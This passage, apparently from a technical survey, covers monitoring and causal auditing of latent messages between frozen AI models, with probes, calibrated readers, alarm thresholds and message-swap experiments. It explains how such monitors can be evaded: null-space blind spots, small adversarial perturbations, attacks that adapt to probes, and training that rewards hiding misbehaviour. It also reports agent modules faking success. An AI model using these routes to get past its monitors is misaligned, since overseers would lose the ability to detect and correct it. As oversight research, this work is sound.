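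The structured outputs let engineers test one component at a time, for instance by checking whether the sensor encoder found every object in a scene. Waymo also uses them for safety checks while the car is driving. But the decoder also receives the learned vectors, so it can act on information that never appears in the list of objects, and a correct list does not prove that the decoder used it. Waymo reports over 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than human drivers in three categories. These figures are for the whole system, so they can't be used to separate the contribution of the structured outputs from that of the learned vectors.

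Waymo applies a stricter check at the other end of the system, where a separate software layer on the car verifies the trajectories that the decoder generates. A trajectory is a series of physical positions, so the software can test it against known obstacles and the limits of the road, whatever information the decoder used.

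## Reading the messages that cross a bridge

Latent messages can take too many possible values for an overseer to log and test one by one. To find out what a message contains, someone has to build a *reader*, a program that takes the message's vectors as input and answers a question about them. The same kinds of reader work on the layers of an ordinary language model, and AI companies already build them for that. A bridge is therefore a better place to monitor only if reading it is more reliable, is more complete or takes fewer resources than reading a layer inside an end-to-end model.

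### Kinds of reader

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values while leaving the model unchanged. They collect vectors from examples whose labels they know, such as harmful and harmless requests. For a *linear probe*, they then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is close to 1 when the vector $h$ comes from a harmful example and close to 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A linear probe measures how far a vector points in one learned direction. It costs almost nothing to run, but it misses any property that does not show up along a single direction.

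Most messages consist of many vectors, and averaging a probe's scores over all of them can drown out a short but important passage. An *attention probe* learns which vectors to weight most heavily. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, write its score as

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\theta_v^\top h_t) + b, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\theta_q^\top h_t)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta_q^\top h_j)}$$

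The learned vector $\theta_v$ measures the evidence in each $h_t$, and $\theta_q$ sets how much weight that evidence gets. Suppose three vectors contain evidence of 0, 0 and 6. A plain average gives 2. If $\theta_q$ scores the vectors 0, 0 and 3, the last one gets 91% of the weight and the result is about 5.5.

Each probe is trained to answer a single question. A language model can answer new questions about the vectors, written in ordinary language, if researchers first train it on examples that combine vectors, questions and correct answers, a method called LatentQA. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small network converts the vectors into input for a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fitted with a small set of trained adapter weights, so the reader is itself a composed system with its own bridge. Every question requires running a whole language model. The answer may also come from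 that model's earlier training instead of from the vectors, so researchers need to repeat the test with the vectors blanked out.

Wang and colleagues' own design, the Calibrated Latent Reader, relies on the fact that many monitoring questions have only a few possible answers. A transformer with 17 million parameters processes the vectors, the question and the candidate answers together. Each candidate can draw on the vectors and the question but not on the other candidates. A small network $g$ then scores candidate $j$, and the scores become probabilities:

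$$\ell_j = g([v_j; h; \nu_j]), \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp \ell_j}{\sum_i \exp \ell_i}$$

Here $v_j$ is the transformer's summary of the candidate, $h$ is the last vector in the input, and $\nu_j$ holds a few numerical features of the candidate.

The readers were tested on a version of GPT-2 that reasons in six steps, using vectors instead of words. Given these vectors, each reader had to pick GPT-2's eventual answer from four options. The linear probe was right 53.4% of the time, the attention probe 65.4%, the new reader 76.1% and the language-model reader 76.8%. With the vectors blanked out, accuracy was 35.9%. The new reader needed about 1/650 of the language-model reader's computation.

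A second task was to judge whether a given number appeared in the reference solution. The linear probe scored 50.1%, no better than guessing, and the new reader scored 76.2%. A linear probe adds separate contributions from the vector and the number, and their sum cannot show whether the two match. Checking a message against a statement is also a matching problem, so linear probes are at a disadvantage there too.

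The new reader could also be adapted to a different model with only 100 to 300 labelled examples. Wang and colleagues kept the trained reader fixed and fitted just a new input layer. The adapted reader did better than one trained from scratch on the same examples. An operator who replaces the sender in a composed system might therefore be able to keep most of the monitor.

All these readers need a question in advance, but visual tokens can also be explored without one. The obvious method is to look up the word embeddings closest to each token, but earlier studies found that this rarely gives a meaningful word. *LatentLens* (2026) instead compares visual tokens with a large pool of vectors taken from the intermediate layers of language models as they process text. A vision-language model acting as judge rated 68% of visual tokens interpretable, averaged over 15 systems and all the layers studied.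 Even systems with a linear projector gave interpretable tokens. An overseer could use this method to check messages for unexpected content. However, the average includes layers inside the receiver as well as the bridge's output, and a description that fits a token may cover only part of what the token contains.

### Checking a message against a public statement

In Wang and colleagues' most direct test of message monitoring, one frozen copy of Qwen3-4B passed its KV cache to another frozen copy. Because the models were identical, the receiver could use the cache without a trained bridge to convert it. The experiment is therefore evidence about latent messages in general, not about any particular bridge.

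Each episode was a computer-generated puzzle. The sender saw public information, plus log records that established a private fact about one of four teams. It sent its cache and published a commitment such as "choose Route 2". Together with the public rules, the commitment implied what the private fact had to be. As a simplified example, if Route 2 is correct only when the fact concerns the red team, a sender that commits to Route 2 should have sent a message about the red team. To simulate a false message, the researchers replaced the sender's cache with one from an episode that was identical except for the private fact.

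The audit breaks the commitment down into $k = 16$ factual questions $q_i$. Ordinary code works out the expected answers $\hat{a}_i$ from the public information and the commitment $c$ alone. The reader sees a compressed version $f(m)$ of the message and gives each expected answer a probability. The average logarithm of these probabilities is the agreement score:

$$\Gamma(m,c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\hat{a}_i \mid f(m), q_i)$$

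The score is −0.11 if the reader gives every expected answer a probability of 0.9, and −2.30 if it gives each one a probability of 0.1. The audit raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$.

The researchers used 8,000 groups of episodes for training, 1,000 to set the threshold and 2,000 for the test. These are the results:

| Reader | Yes/no questions about the private fact | Which of four teams | Substitutions caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
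|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, vectors blanked out | 50.0% | 25.3% | 4.3% | not reported |
| Linear probe | 67.0% | 46.2% | 21.8% | not reported |
| Two-layer probe | 68.3% | 45.5% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Attention probe | 71.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Calibrated Latent Reader | 99.5% | 99.3% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

The false-alarm rates in the column headings are targets. For the new reader, the measured rates were 5.07% and 0.93%.

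The attention probe caught more substitutions than the new reader, even though it was much worse at the yes/no questions, so the audit does not depend on the new design. Both successful readers can pick out the relevant part of a message, and this ability probably matters most. When Wang and colleagues gave their reader only the part of the cache covering the log records, it identified the right team 99.9% of the time.

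Breaking the commitment into several questions was essential. The new reader caught 28.7% of substitutions with one question and 72.8% with four. When the researchers asked it directly whether a message was consistent with the commitment, it was right only 51.0% of the time. They also trained a classifier to separate genuine messages from substituted ones, but it caught 4.9% of substitutions, about the same as the false-alarm rate. A substituted message is a normal message from another episode, so it looks wrong only when compared with the sender's statement.

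An auditor therefore needs a public statement to compare with the message, and needs to know which facts that statement implies. The puzzles supplied both, but in ordinary use a sender may make no checkable statement, or may make one that depends on facts nobody thought to ask about. The new reader's accuracy on yes/no questions also fell from 99.5% to 88.4% when they were phrased differently from those in training. The audit checks only whether the message is consistent with the commitment, so a message can pass even when the sender's final answer is wrong.

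### Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold $\tau$ comes from *conformal calibration*, which controls the false-alarm rate without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The auditor scores $n$ messages known to be clean and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 clean messages and a target of 5%, the position is $\lfloor 0.05 \times 1{,}001 \rfloor = 50$. Any later message that scores below the 50th lowest clean score triggers an alarm.

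This works because a new clean message from the same source as the 1,000 is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions when all the messages are ranked by score. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the lowest 50, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This limit holds however good the reader is, but a poor reader catches fewer false messages.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a busy system. A million clean messages a day would produce about 50,000 false alarms. If another 100 messages were substituted, the new reader would catch about 93 of them, so only about one alarm in 540 would be real. With a 1% target, there would be about 10,000 false alarms and 84 real ones, so about one alarm in 120 would be real. Nobody could investigate so many alarms by hand, so the audit would have to filter messages for a slower, more accurate check.

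Lowering the target requires more clean examples. A target of 0.01%, which would allow about 100 false alarms a day, requires at least 9,999 clean messages. With fewer, the position in the formula is zero and the alarm never sounds. Wang and colleagues ran into this limit on a second set of tasks, where they had only 20 groups of clean messages, so no alarm was possible at a 1% target.

The 5% figure is also an average over possible sets of calibration messages. A particular set of 1,000 may be unrepresentative, so the daily total could easily be anywhere from about 37,000 to 64,000. Smaller calibration sets are riskier. Guan and colleagues used only 51 safe responses to set their monitors' thresholds, aiming for 5% false alarms. One of their probes had a rate of 19.0% on the test data.

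The guarantee holds only while new clean messages resemble the calibration messages. Freezing the sender and the bridge ensures that the same input keeps producing the same message, but users can still submit new kinds of input, so the operator has to recalibrate from time to time.

### The blind spot of a compressed reading

KV caches are too large for a small reader to take in whole, so the audit uses the compressed version $f(m)$. Selecting layers, averaging over tokens and projecting to fewer numbers are all linear steps, which means that $f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)$. The *null space* of $f$ is the set of changes $\delta$ for which $f(\delta) = 0$. Adding any such change to a message gives

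$$f(m + \delta) = f(m) + f(\delta) = f(m)$$

The audit depends on the message only through $f(m)$, so its score stays exactly the same for every question. The receiver gets $m + \delta$ in full, so it may behave differently.

For example, suppose a message has three numbers and the auditor reads only the first two. The messages (4, 7, 1) and (4, 7, 9) then look identical. Every linear summary with fewer numbers than the message has directions like this, although they usually involve combinations of many numbers. A standard result of linear algebra gives the minimum size of the blind spot:

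$$\dim \ker f \;\ge\; \dim m - \dim f(m)$$

The left-hand side is the number of independent directions in the null space. Qwen3-4B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of 36 layers, or 73,728 per token, so the cache for a 200-token message has about 14.7 million numbers. The summary has 512 numbers for each of four layers and each group of tokens, or 40,960 for 20 groups. At least 99.7% of the independent directions in which the message could change would then be invisible to the auditor. A more powerful reader or a longer list of questions would not help, because the information is missing from the reader's input.

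A smaller message shrinks this blind spot because an auditor can read more or all of it. BLIP-2's message has 24,576 numbers, fewer than the summary in the example above, so a reader could take in the whole message, and $f$ would have no null space.

Reading every number removes the blind spot that compression guarantees, but the reader may still give the same answers for two messages that the receiver treats differently. In Wang and colleagues' tests, small deliberate changes to messages defeated the audit in most cases, even when the auditor read from every layer. The 93.1% detection rate therefore applies to substitutions by someone who is not trying to evade the audit.

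Wang and colleagues describe the audit as a complement to *authenticated transport*, which uses cryptography to check that nobody altered a message on its way. Authentication would expose tampering by an outsider anywhere between the two models, but it offers no protection if the sender itself produces a misleading message, which is the main concern of people who worry about untrustworthy models.

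### Monitors inside ordinary models

A language model trained end to end also produces a vector for every token at every layer, and a monitor can read those vectors while the model runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

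Probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. An attention probe still computes a weighted average, so thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. One of the team's fixes uses the highest score in the input instead of the average, so adding harmless text cannot dilute it.

They also combined probes with a language model that reads the text. The probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone while referring about 8% of cases to the language model. In another comparison, a combination did better than the language model alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. This arrangement would suit the message audit, which needs a second check for its many false alarms. However, Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks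 that adapt to the monitor.

Reflection AI has built a similar monitor for its language model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents used tools. The probe updates a running summary at every token, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. The language model Kimi K3, given the same passages as text, caught 72.7% of the harmful ones.

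False alarms were much rarer in ordinary programming work, where the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions. With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring reduced the system's output by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already got past Beam's own safeguards. The share of attack attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well it would withstand attackers trying to evade it. On isolated requests, the text-reading models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

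Stopping a system based on its internal values doesn't require a bridge either. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves ordinary language models. A probe can abort a request before the model produces its next token, or it can run in parallel, which adds no delay but means it cannot intervene as quickly.

Monitors that read text can do better than probes that read a model's internal values. Guan and colleagues compared four probes on Qwen2.5-32B with two text monitors, using 829 of the model's responses to jailbreak prompts. They report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen safe one. The best probe reached 0.982, and the better text monitor, Qwen3Guard, reached 0.996.

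They also tested the monitors on responses that were still being written. The best probe for this task used the highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens. It detected 91.3% of harmful responses, typically 14% of the way through, and falsely flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard detected 94.8%, typically 3% of the way through, and falsely flagged 5.8%. The probe's clearest advantage was efficiency, since Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation.

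That saving disappears when the probe is not attached to the model it monitors. To score the responses of smaller models, Guan and colleagues had to run the text through Qwen2.5-32B and read the resulting vectors. The probes were also less accurate in this setting. On responses from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.887, while the better of the two text monitors reached 0.955. A probe on a bridge needs no extra model run because it reads a message that already exists, but the same is true of a probe on any layer of an ordinary model.

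### Acting on an alarm

A monitor is useful only if someone can act on its alarms. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless data. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 5.8% to 50.0% under two kinds of jailbreak. They then tried two responses to an alarm. *Blocking* replaces the flagged answer with a refusal. *Regeneration* gives the request and the flagged answer back to the model, with instructions to write a safe replacement.

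Both methods reduced harmful compliance to 4.2%. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 10.8% to 12.4% with blocking and 12.0% with regeneration. Blocking worked consistently across the tested models, but how well regeneration worked depended on the model. Both methods act only once the answer is complete, so the system has to hold the answer back until the monitor has finished.

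Blocking also worked without reading internal values. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, blocking with the probe reduced harmful compliance from 18.5% to 2.2% under one jailbreak and from 9.6% to 3.5% under the other. Blocking with Qwen3Guard, which does not read them, reduced it to 2.2% and 1.6%. Both jailbreaks were standard ones, not tailored to the monitors.

Any of these monitors, on a bridge or elsewhere, may become less reliable if developers train the system against it, because training can reward the system for hiding misbehaviour as well as for stopping it.

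### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested the same reader on a bridge and inside a comparable jointly trained model, and the existing figures cannot replace that comparison. Wang and colleagues and Alfano and colleagues both report a detection rate of 93.1% with a 5% false-alarm target, but the match is a coincidence. One study tested detection of false facts in artificial messages between two small models, and the other tested detection of harmful passages in long sessions with a very large model.

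A fair test would use two systems built from the same encoder, language model and training data, with the components frozen in only one. Researchers would train the same reader with the same labels on the bridge of the frozen system and at the matching point in the other. They could then compare the readers' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, and check whether each reader still worked after its system was trained further.

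The closest study to such a test is *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024), which examines where visual information travels. It compared models trained from scratch on images and text, such as Chameleon, with models built on a pretrained language model, such as a version of LLaVA. For both groups, it measured whether images with similar internal vectors showed the same kind of object. By this measure, Chameleon and LLaVA held similarly clear information about the image, but Chameleon concentrated it in a single token that marks the end of the image, while LLaVA spread it over the image's many tokens.

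Serra and colleagues then stopped the text from drawing on particular tokens. When they blocked the end-of-image token, Chameleon's score on questions about pictures fell from 0.51 to 0.25, and its captioning score from 0.48 to 0.04. Blocking all the other image tokens did less damage, leaving scores of 0.40 and 0.27. In LLaVA, blocking the end-of-image token made almost no difference, while blocking the others reduced both scores to nearly zero. In Emu3, another model trained from scratch, captioning depended mainly on the end-of-image token, but answers to questions depended more on the other image tokens.

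So joint training can produce a narrower passage than assembling pretrained parts, the opposite of what one would expect from the case for bridges. But the comparison is limited because the models differ in their encoders and training data, the LLaVA version's language model was fine-tuned instead of frozen, and the measurements come from layers inside the models, not from the output of a bridge.

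The narrow passage in the jointly trained models also depends on how they are trained. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models with the end-of-image token blocked, and it learned to send the information through other tokens with little loss of performance. Anyone monitoring that token would have to check after each round of training whether the information still passed through it. In a composed system like LLaVA, further training can change the format of the message, but the image still has to enter through the bridge.

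## Testing whether a message affects the receiver

A reader can show that a message contains a fact, but the receiver may still ignore that fact. For example, a sender's cache might reveal which team a log record concerns, while the receiver answers from the question alone. An alarm about such a message would be misleading, and blocking the message would not change the answer. Conversely, a message that no reader can interpret may determine the answer.

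Research on communication between artificial agents distinguishes *positive signalling*, where the message depends on what the sender knows, from *positive listening*, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that widely used measures could confirm signalling in systems where the receiver ignored the messages entirely.

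A clear boundary between sender and receiver makes it easy to test whether a message affects the receiver. An experimenter replaces the message just before it enters the receiver, keeps the receiver's weights, prompt and settings fixed, and compares the outputs. Nobody has to interpret the message, and because the experimenter replaces all of it, the test covers information that a compressed reading could miss. But the receiver has to run again for every replacement, and the result is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a particular message had an effect.

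### What to put in place of the message

The simplest test is to remove the message. If the receiver's accuracy falls, the message helped, but perhaps only by prompting the receiver to answer in the right format.

Experimenters can also keep the message's size and change its numbers. A *zeroed* message has every number set to zero. This differs from sending nothing, because a zeroed KV cache still occupies positions that the receiver attends to. A *random* message has numbers drawn to match the mean and spread of the original. Both are very unlike the messages the receiver normally gets, so they may disrupt it for reasons unrelated to what the original message contained.

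A better control is a message that the same sender produced for a different question, since it is a normal message with the wrong content. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) shuffle the messages within each batch so that each question is paired with a message produced for another. The receiver still gets the same set of messages, and only the pairing changes.

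Let $U_{\text{cur}}$ be the receiver's accuracy with the message for the current question, $U_{\text{oth}}$ its accuracy with a message from another question, and $U_0$ its accuracy with no message. Zhang and Emu split the overall effect of the message into two parts:

$$U_{\text{cur}} - U_0 = (U_{\text{oth}} - U_0) + (U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{oth}})$$

The first part is the *other-example effect*, which remains even when the content is wrong. The second is the *content effect*, the value of having the right message. The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts $U_{\text{oth}}$.

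The receiver can also produce a message for itself, using the same method and amount of computation. The difference $U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{self}}$ measures what a separate sender adds.

Accuracy can miss changes that leave the final answer the same, so Zhang and Emu also compare the probabilities that the receiver gives to possible next tokens. Because these comparisons often disagreed with accuracy, an auditor needs both kinds of measure. On some benchmarks the message greatly changed the first token's probabilities without improving the answers, and on MATH-500 it improved the answers in runs where those probabilities hardly changed.

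### Small effects that hide larger ones

Both audits examined LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It consists of several copies of one frozen language model. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Instead of writing text, each agent before the solver feeds its last layer's output back in as its next input, typically 40 to 80 times. A fixed matrix, calculated from the model's embedding tables, makes these outputs resemble normal inputs. The agent then passes on its KV cache, which the system places in front of the next agent's own cache. This requires no trained bridge because the models are identical.

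Zou and colleagues report that the sequential version was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same agents exchanging text. They also prove that receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the earlier agents' outputs directly, and call the transfer lossless. The proof shows only that the message arrives intact, which doesn't guarantee that it affects the receiver's output.

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), on the harder MATH-500, and on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The effects are in percentage points:

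| Model and benchmark | Questions | Runs | Overall effect | Other-example effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
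| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, the channel has little net effect because two larger effects nearly cancel. Receiving any message lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about six points, and having the right content raised it by about five. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Both effects change sign for the 8B model, but that may be chance, since a content effect of −2.29 points amounts to fewer than three answers out of 120.

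On MATH-500, the 4B model gained 15 points, and more than half of that gain remained when the message came from a different problem. The interval for the effect of the message's content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so having the right content may account for almost none of the gain or most of it. For the 8B model, the interval for this effect includes zero.

On GSM8K, the 4B model scored about two points higher with a message it had generated itself than with the sender's, although that interval also includes zero. On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. The sender's message also raised its score by 10 points over no message, so the self-generated message gave no improvement, while a message about the wrong problem gave an eight-point improvement. This pattern is hard to explain by the content of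 the messages, but it may be due to chance, since the test used only 40 questions and one run.

### When the receiver needs the message

If swapping messages makes no difference, the channel may be carrying nothing, or the receiver may not need what it carries. Cheng and colleagues distinguished these cases by writing questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender saw a list of four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question that gave one of the signal words and asked which of four names went with it.

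With Qwen3-8B in every role, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's list contained nothing relevant, the receiver got between 117 and 126 right, about the 25% expected from guessing.

With another question's cache, the receiver got only 53 to 60 right, well below chance. About 64% of the time, it gave the answer that fitted the other question's list. This is better evidence that the message affects the receiver than the perfect score, because the receiver's answers followed the message even when it was wrong for the question. The results were similar for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4. Mistral-Nemo-12B did worst, with 84% to 86% correct, even though it answered almost perfectly when the facts were in its own prompt.

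These tests show that the cache delivers facts, but not that the "latent thoughts" carry them. The cache also contains the sender's processed prompt, including the list. In a LatentMAS setting that discards the prompt and passes on only the latent thoughts, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the receiver got the right cache or the wrong one. This result is inconclusive because most outputs in that setting contained no recognisable answer, but it is what one would expect if the facts had travelled in the copied prompt.

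### When the receiver can manage alone

Most published gains come from standard benchmarks, where every agent sees the question. Cheng and colleagues repeated the swap on such benchmarks, with 500 questions per benchmark and five runs. They used an equivalence test because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. The test passes only if the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance, which they set at 2.8 points to match the gain Zou and colleagues had reported.

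All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed the test. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with both the right and the wrong caches, with a 90% confidence interval of about one point either way. The only detectable advantage for the right caches was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Mistral-Nemo-12B did slightly better with the wrong caches, but its results were too variable to pass the test. Random caches cut accuracy to below 2% in every case, so the receivers' answers did depend on the cache to some extent.

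For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, one audit found a content effect of 5.17 points and the other found 1.52. The two teams used different questions and their settings were not identical, so the figures do not contradict each other. The second is probably the better guide because it comes from 2,500 answers per condition instead of 300.

MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Qwen3-8B's accuracy there was:

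- 75.20% with the right cache
- 74.80% with another question's cache
- 64.20% with no cache
- 60.52% with a zeroed cache

The swap shows that only 0.4 of the 14.7 points lost through zeroing depended on having the right message, a negligible amount at most. Another 10.6 points came from having any normal cache, and the zeros themselves caused the remaining 3.7-point loss, which matters to anyone planning to switch off a component by zeroing. Testing only zeroing would have credited the message with all 14.7 points. Part of the 10.6 points was formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise, compared with 34 with the right cache.

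A relay can also make a capable receiver worse. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored 95.6% with no cache and 88.3% with the right one.

### Two other channels and a trained bridge

Cheng and colleagues ran their made-up facts through two further systems, again with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. *KVComm* (2025) passes on only selected layers of the cache, chosen by how much attention they attract and by their depth. In this test it sent 11 of 36. C2C, the system described in *Cache-to-Cache*, uses a trained projector, and here it connected a Qwen2.5-7B sender to the receiver. The figures are averages over three runs of 500 questions:

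| Channel | Right message | Another question's message | Sender lacks the relevant facts | Zeroed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% |

KVComm transferred some of the facts. In every run, accuracy was 7 to 11 points higher with the right message than with another question's message, roughly a tenth of the difference for LatentMAS. C2C showed no detectable transfer, and the right message gave higher accuracy than another question's message in some runs and lower accuracy in others. Yet zeroing C2C's message cut accuracy from 23% to 6%, so an audit based on zeroing would have suggested that the channel was active.

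A likely reason is that both models read the same text during C2C's training, which did little to teach the projector to carry facts that the receiver lacked. The paper's experiments are consistent with this. On four benchmarks, a small Qwen3 receiver averaged 41.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with C2C and a copy of itself as the sender, and 48.0% with a different model as the sender. About three quarters of the improvement over fine-tuning therefore did not require a different model. When the projected cache replaced the receiver's own instead of being combined with it, accuracy fell to 20.7%.

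C2C's benchmark gains may still be real. Cheng and colleagues tested a pair of models for which the original paper gives no detailed results. Trained cache bridges may also still be able to carry content. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), only the sender saw the question. C2C scored between 0% and 3% on MATH-500, while a different learned transformation between an 8B and a 4B model reached 81.6%.

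The clearest evidence for a small trained bridge between frozen models comes from diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, froze two such agents and trained a channel that carries four vectors of 128 numbers. In one test, each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options. The receiver scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with one from another question. In the terms used above:

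$$+8.2 = -25.8 + 34.0$$

A wrong message was therefore far worse than no message. Gazzaev and colleagues also changed single facts on the sender's side to see whether the answer followed. The receiver's answer matched the substituted fact 72.9% of the time in a lookup task with a very small model, and every time in a task with the seven-billion-parameter model Dream-7B.

An auditor learns more from this kind of substitution than from a swap, because the auditor can predict which answer should appear. But these bridges were trained for each task with labelled answers, and for the smallest model the training explicitly rewarded distinguishing right messages from wrong ones. The results show that a small bridge can control a frozen receiver, but they don't show that bridges trained in other ways usually do.

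### Connections in name only

In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an agent built around a local language model. The agent's documentation lists 25 modules with names such as "global workspace" and "theory of mind". For each module, they traced the code to see whether the value it computed affected the agent's actions or the content the agent returned.

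None of the 25 modules affected what the agent did next. For 18 of them, the value never reached any output. Four others supplied only decorative text or unused data. Two did real work, but the agent discarded the results or replaced them with a mock success. The last one called a language model without using the seven intermediate results it had just computed.

Many of these modules would look active in a log. The "global workspace" gave the same consciousness score for 200 different inputs, and a method for broadcasting between "hemispheres" ran without sending anything. The "thalamic filter" had connections to four other modules but called none of them.

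Chen and colleagues got the figure of 18 by having language-model agents read the code, without a second independent check. They ran experiments on 11 of the modules, and none contradicted the code reading. They also repaired two modules. One was a planner whose success rate on 36 tasks rose from 2.8% to 100%, so the audit could recognise a module that worked. The audit covers only one repository, chosen because it contained such claims, so it does not show how common the problem is.

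A labelled arrow in a system diagram is therefore a hypothesis that the message sent along it affects the receiver. Before placing a monitor on a connection, an auditor should check that changing the message changes what the receiver does. Otherwise, the monitor may accurately record messages that have no effect.

A module can also affect another module when the diagram shows no arrow between them. One of the 18 modules, "holographic memory", reset the random-number generator that the whole program shared. No other module used holographic memory's output, but running it changed the random choices that other modules made.

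### The same test inside an end-to-end model

Researchers also swap internal values within a single model, using a technique called *activation patching*. They run the model on two inputs, save some internal values from the first run and insert them at the same place in the second. If the output moves toward the first run's answer, those values helped to produce that answer. Cheng and colleagues describe their swap as a version of this technique applied between agents. The same precautions apply. In particular, values from real inputs are preferable to random noise, which can push a model into states it would never otherwise reach.

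Patching can also show which part of a message matters. Zhang and Emu propose starting with another question's message, restoring one component $C$ of the right message, and measuring how much of the effect returns:

$$\text{NLD}(C) = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{rest}(C)} - \text{LD}_{\text{oth}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{cur}} - \text{LD}_{\text{oth}}}$$

Each LD is a difference in log-probability that measures how strongly the receiver favours the answer. The result is near 1 when the component accounts for nearly all of the effect and near 0 when it accounts for little.

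A positive result from patching is as strong inside an end-to-end model as at a bridge, but a negative result is weaker inside an end-to-end model. If replacing the vector for one token at one layer changes nothing, the information may have travelled through other tokens. In Chameleon, for example, some visual information probably still got through after Serra and colleagues blocked the end-of-image token. Researchers can instead replace every token's vector at a layer, but that also replaces the user's question. Patching at a bridge replaces the sender's whole contribution and leaves the question unchanged, so the result shows what the receiver would have done if the sender had sent something else.

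That advantage depends on there being no bypasses. A bypass can mislead an auditor when the receiver has another source for the same information. When Cheng and colleagues also put the made-up facts in the receiver's prompt, it answered all 500 questions correctly in every run, even when it received the cache from a different question. The measured effect of the cache's content was zero, although the same channel had determined the answers when the receiver had no other source. A null result on ordinary benchmarks therefore does not show that a bridge is harmless. Auditors need test cases in which only the sender has the deciding fact.

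The sender may also influence the receiver by a route outside the bridge, such as a shared file or the random-number generator above. Swapping messages at the bridge can't reveal that influence, so an auditor also has to hold the message fixed and vary the sender's input. Cheng and colleagues came close to this test for one set of facts. When the cache contained nothing relevant, the receiver did no better than guessing, so the facts weren't reaching it by another route. But their agents shared no other channel, and none of these message-swapping audits tested agents that did share one.

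## What happens to safety training when frozen models are joined

A message that changes a receiver's answers may also change which requests the receiver refuses. Developers usually test a language model's refusals before anyone connects it to another model, and freezing its weights might seem to preserve what those tests found. Huzaifa and colleagues checked this by running the same frozen models with text messages and with latent ones. They built three systems from open language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

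- In the *two-agent* system, a Llama model plans and a Qwen model solves. Each has about 3 billion parameters.
- In the *sequential* system, a planner, a refiner and a solver work in turn. They are Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.
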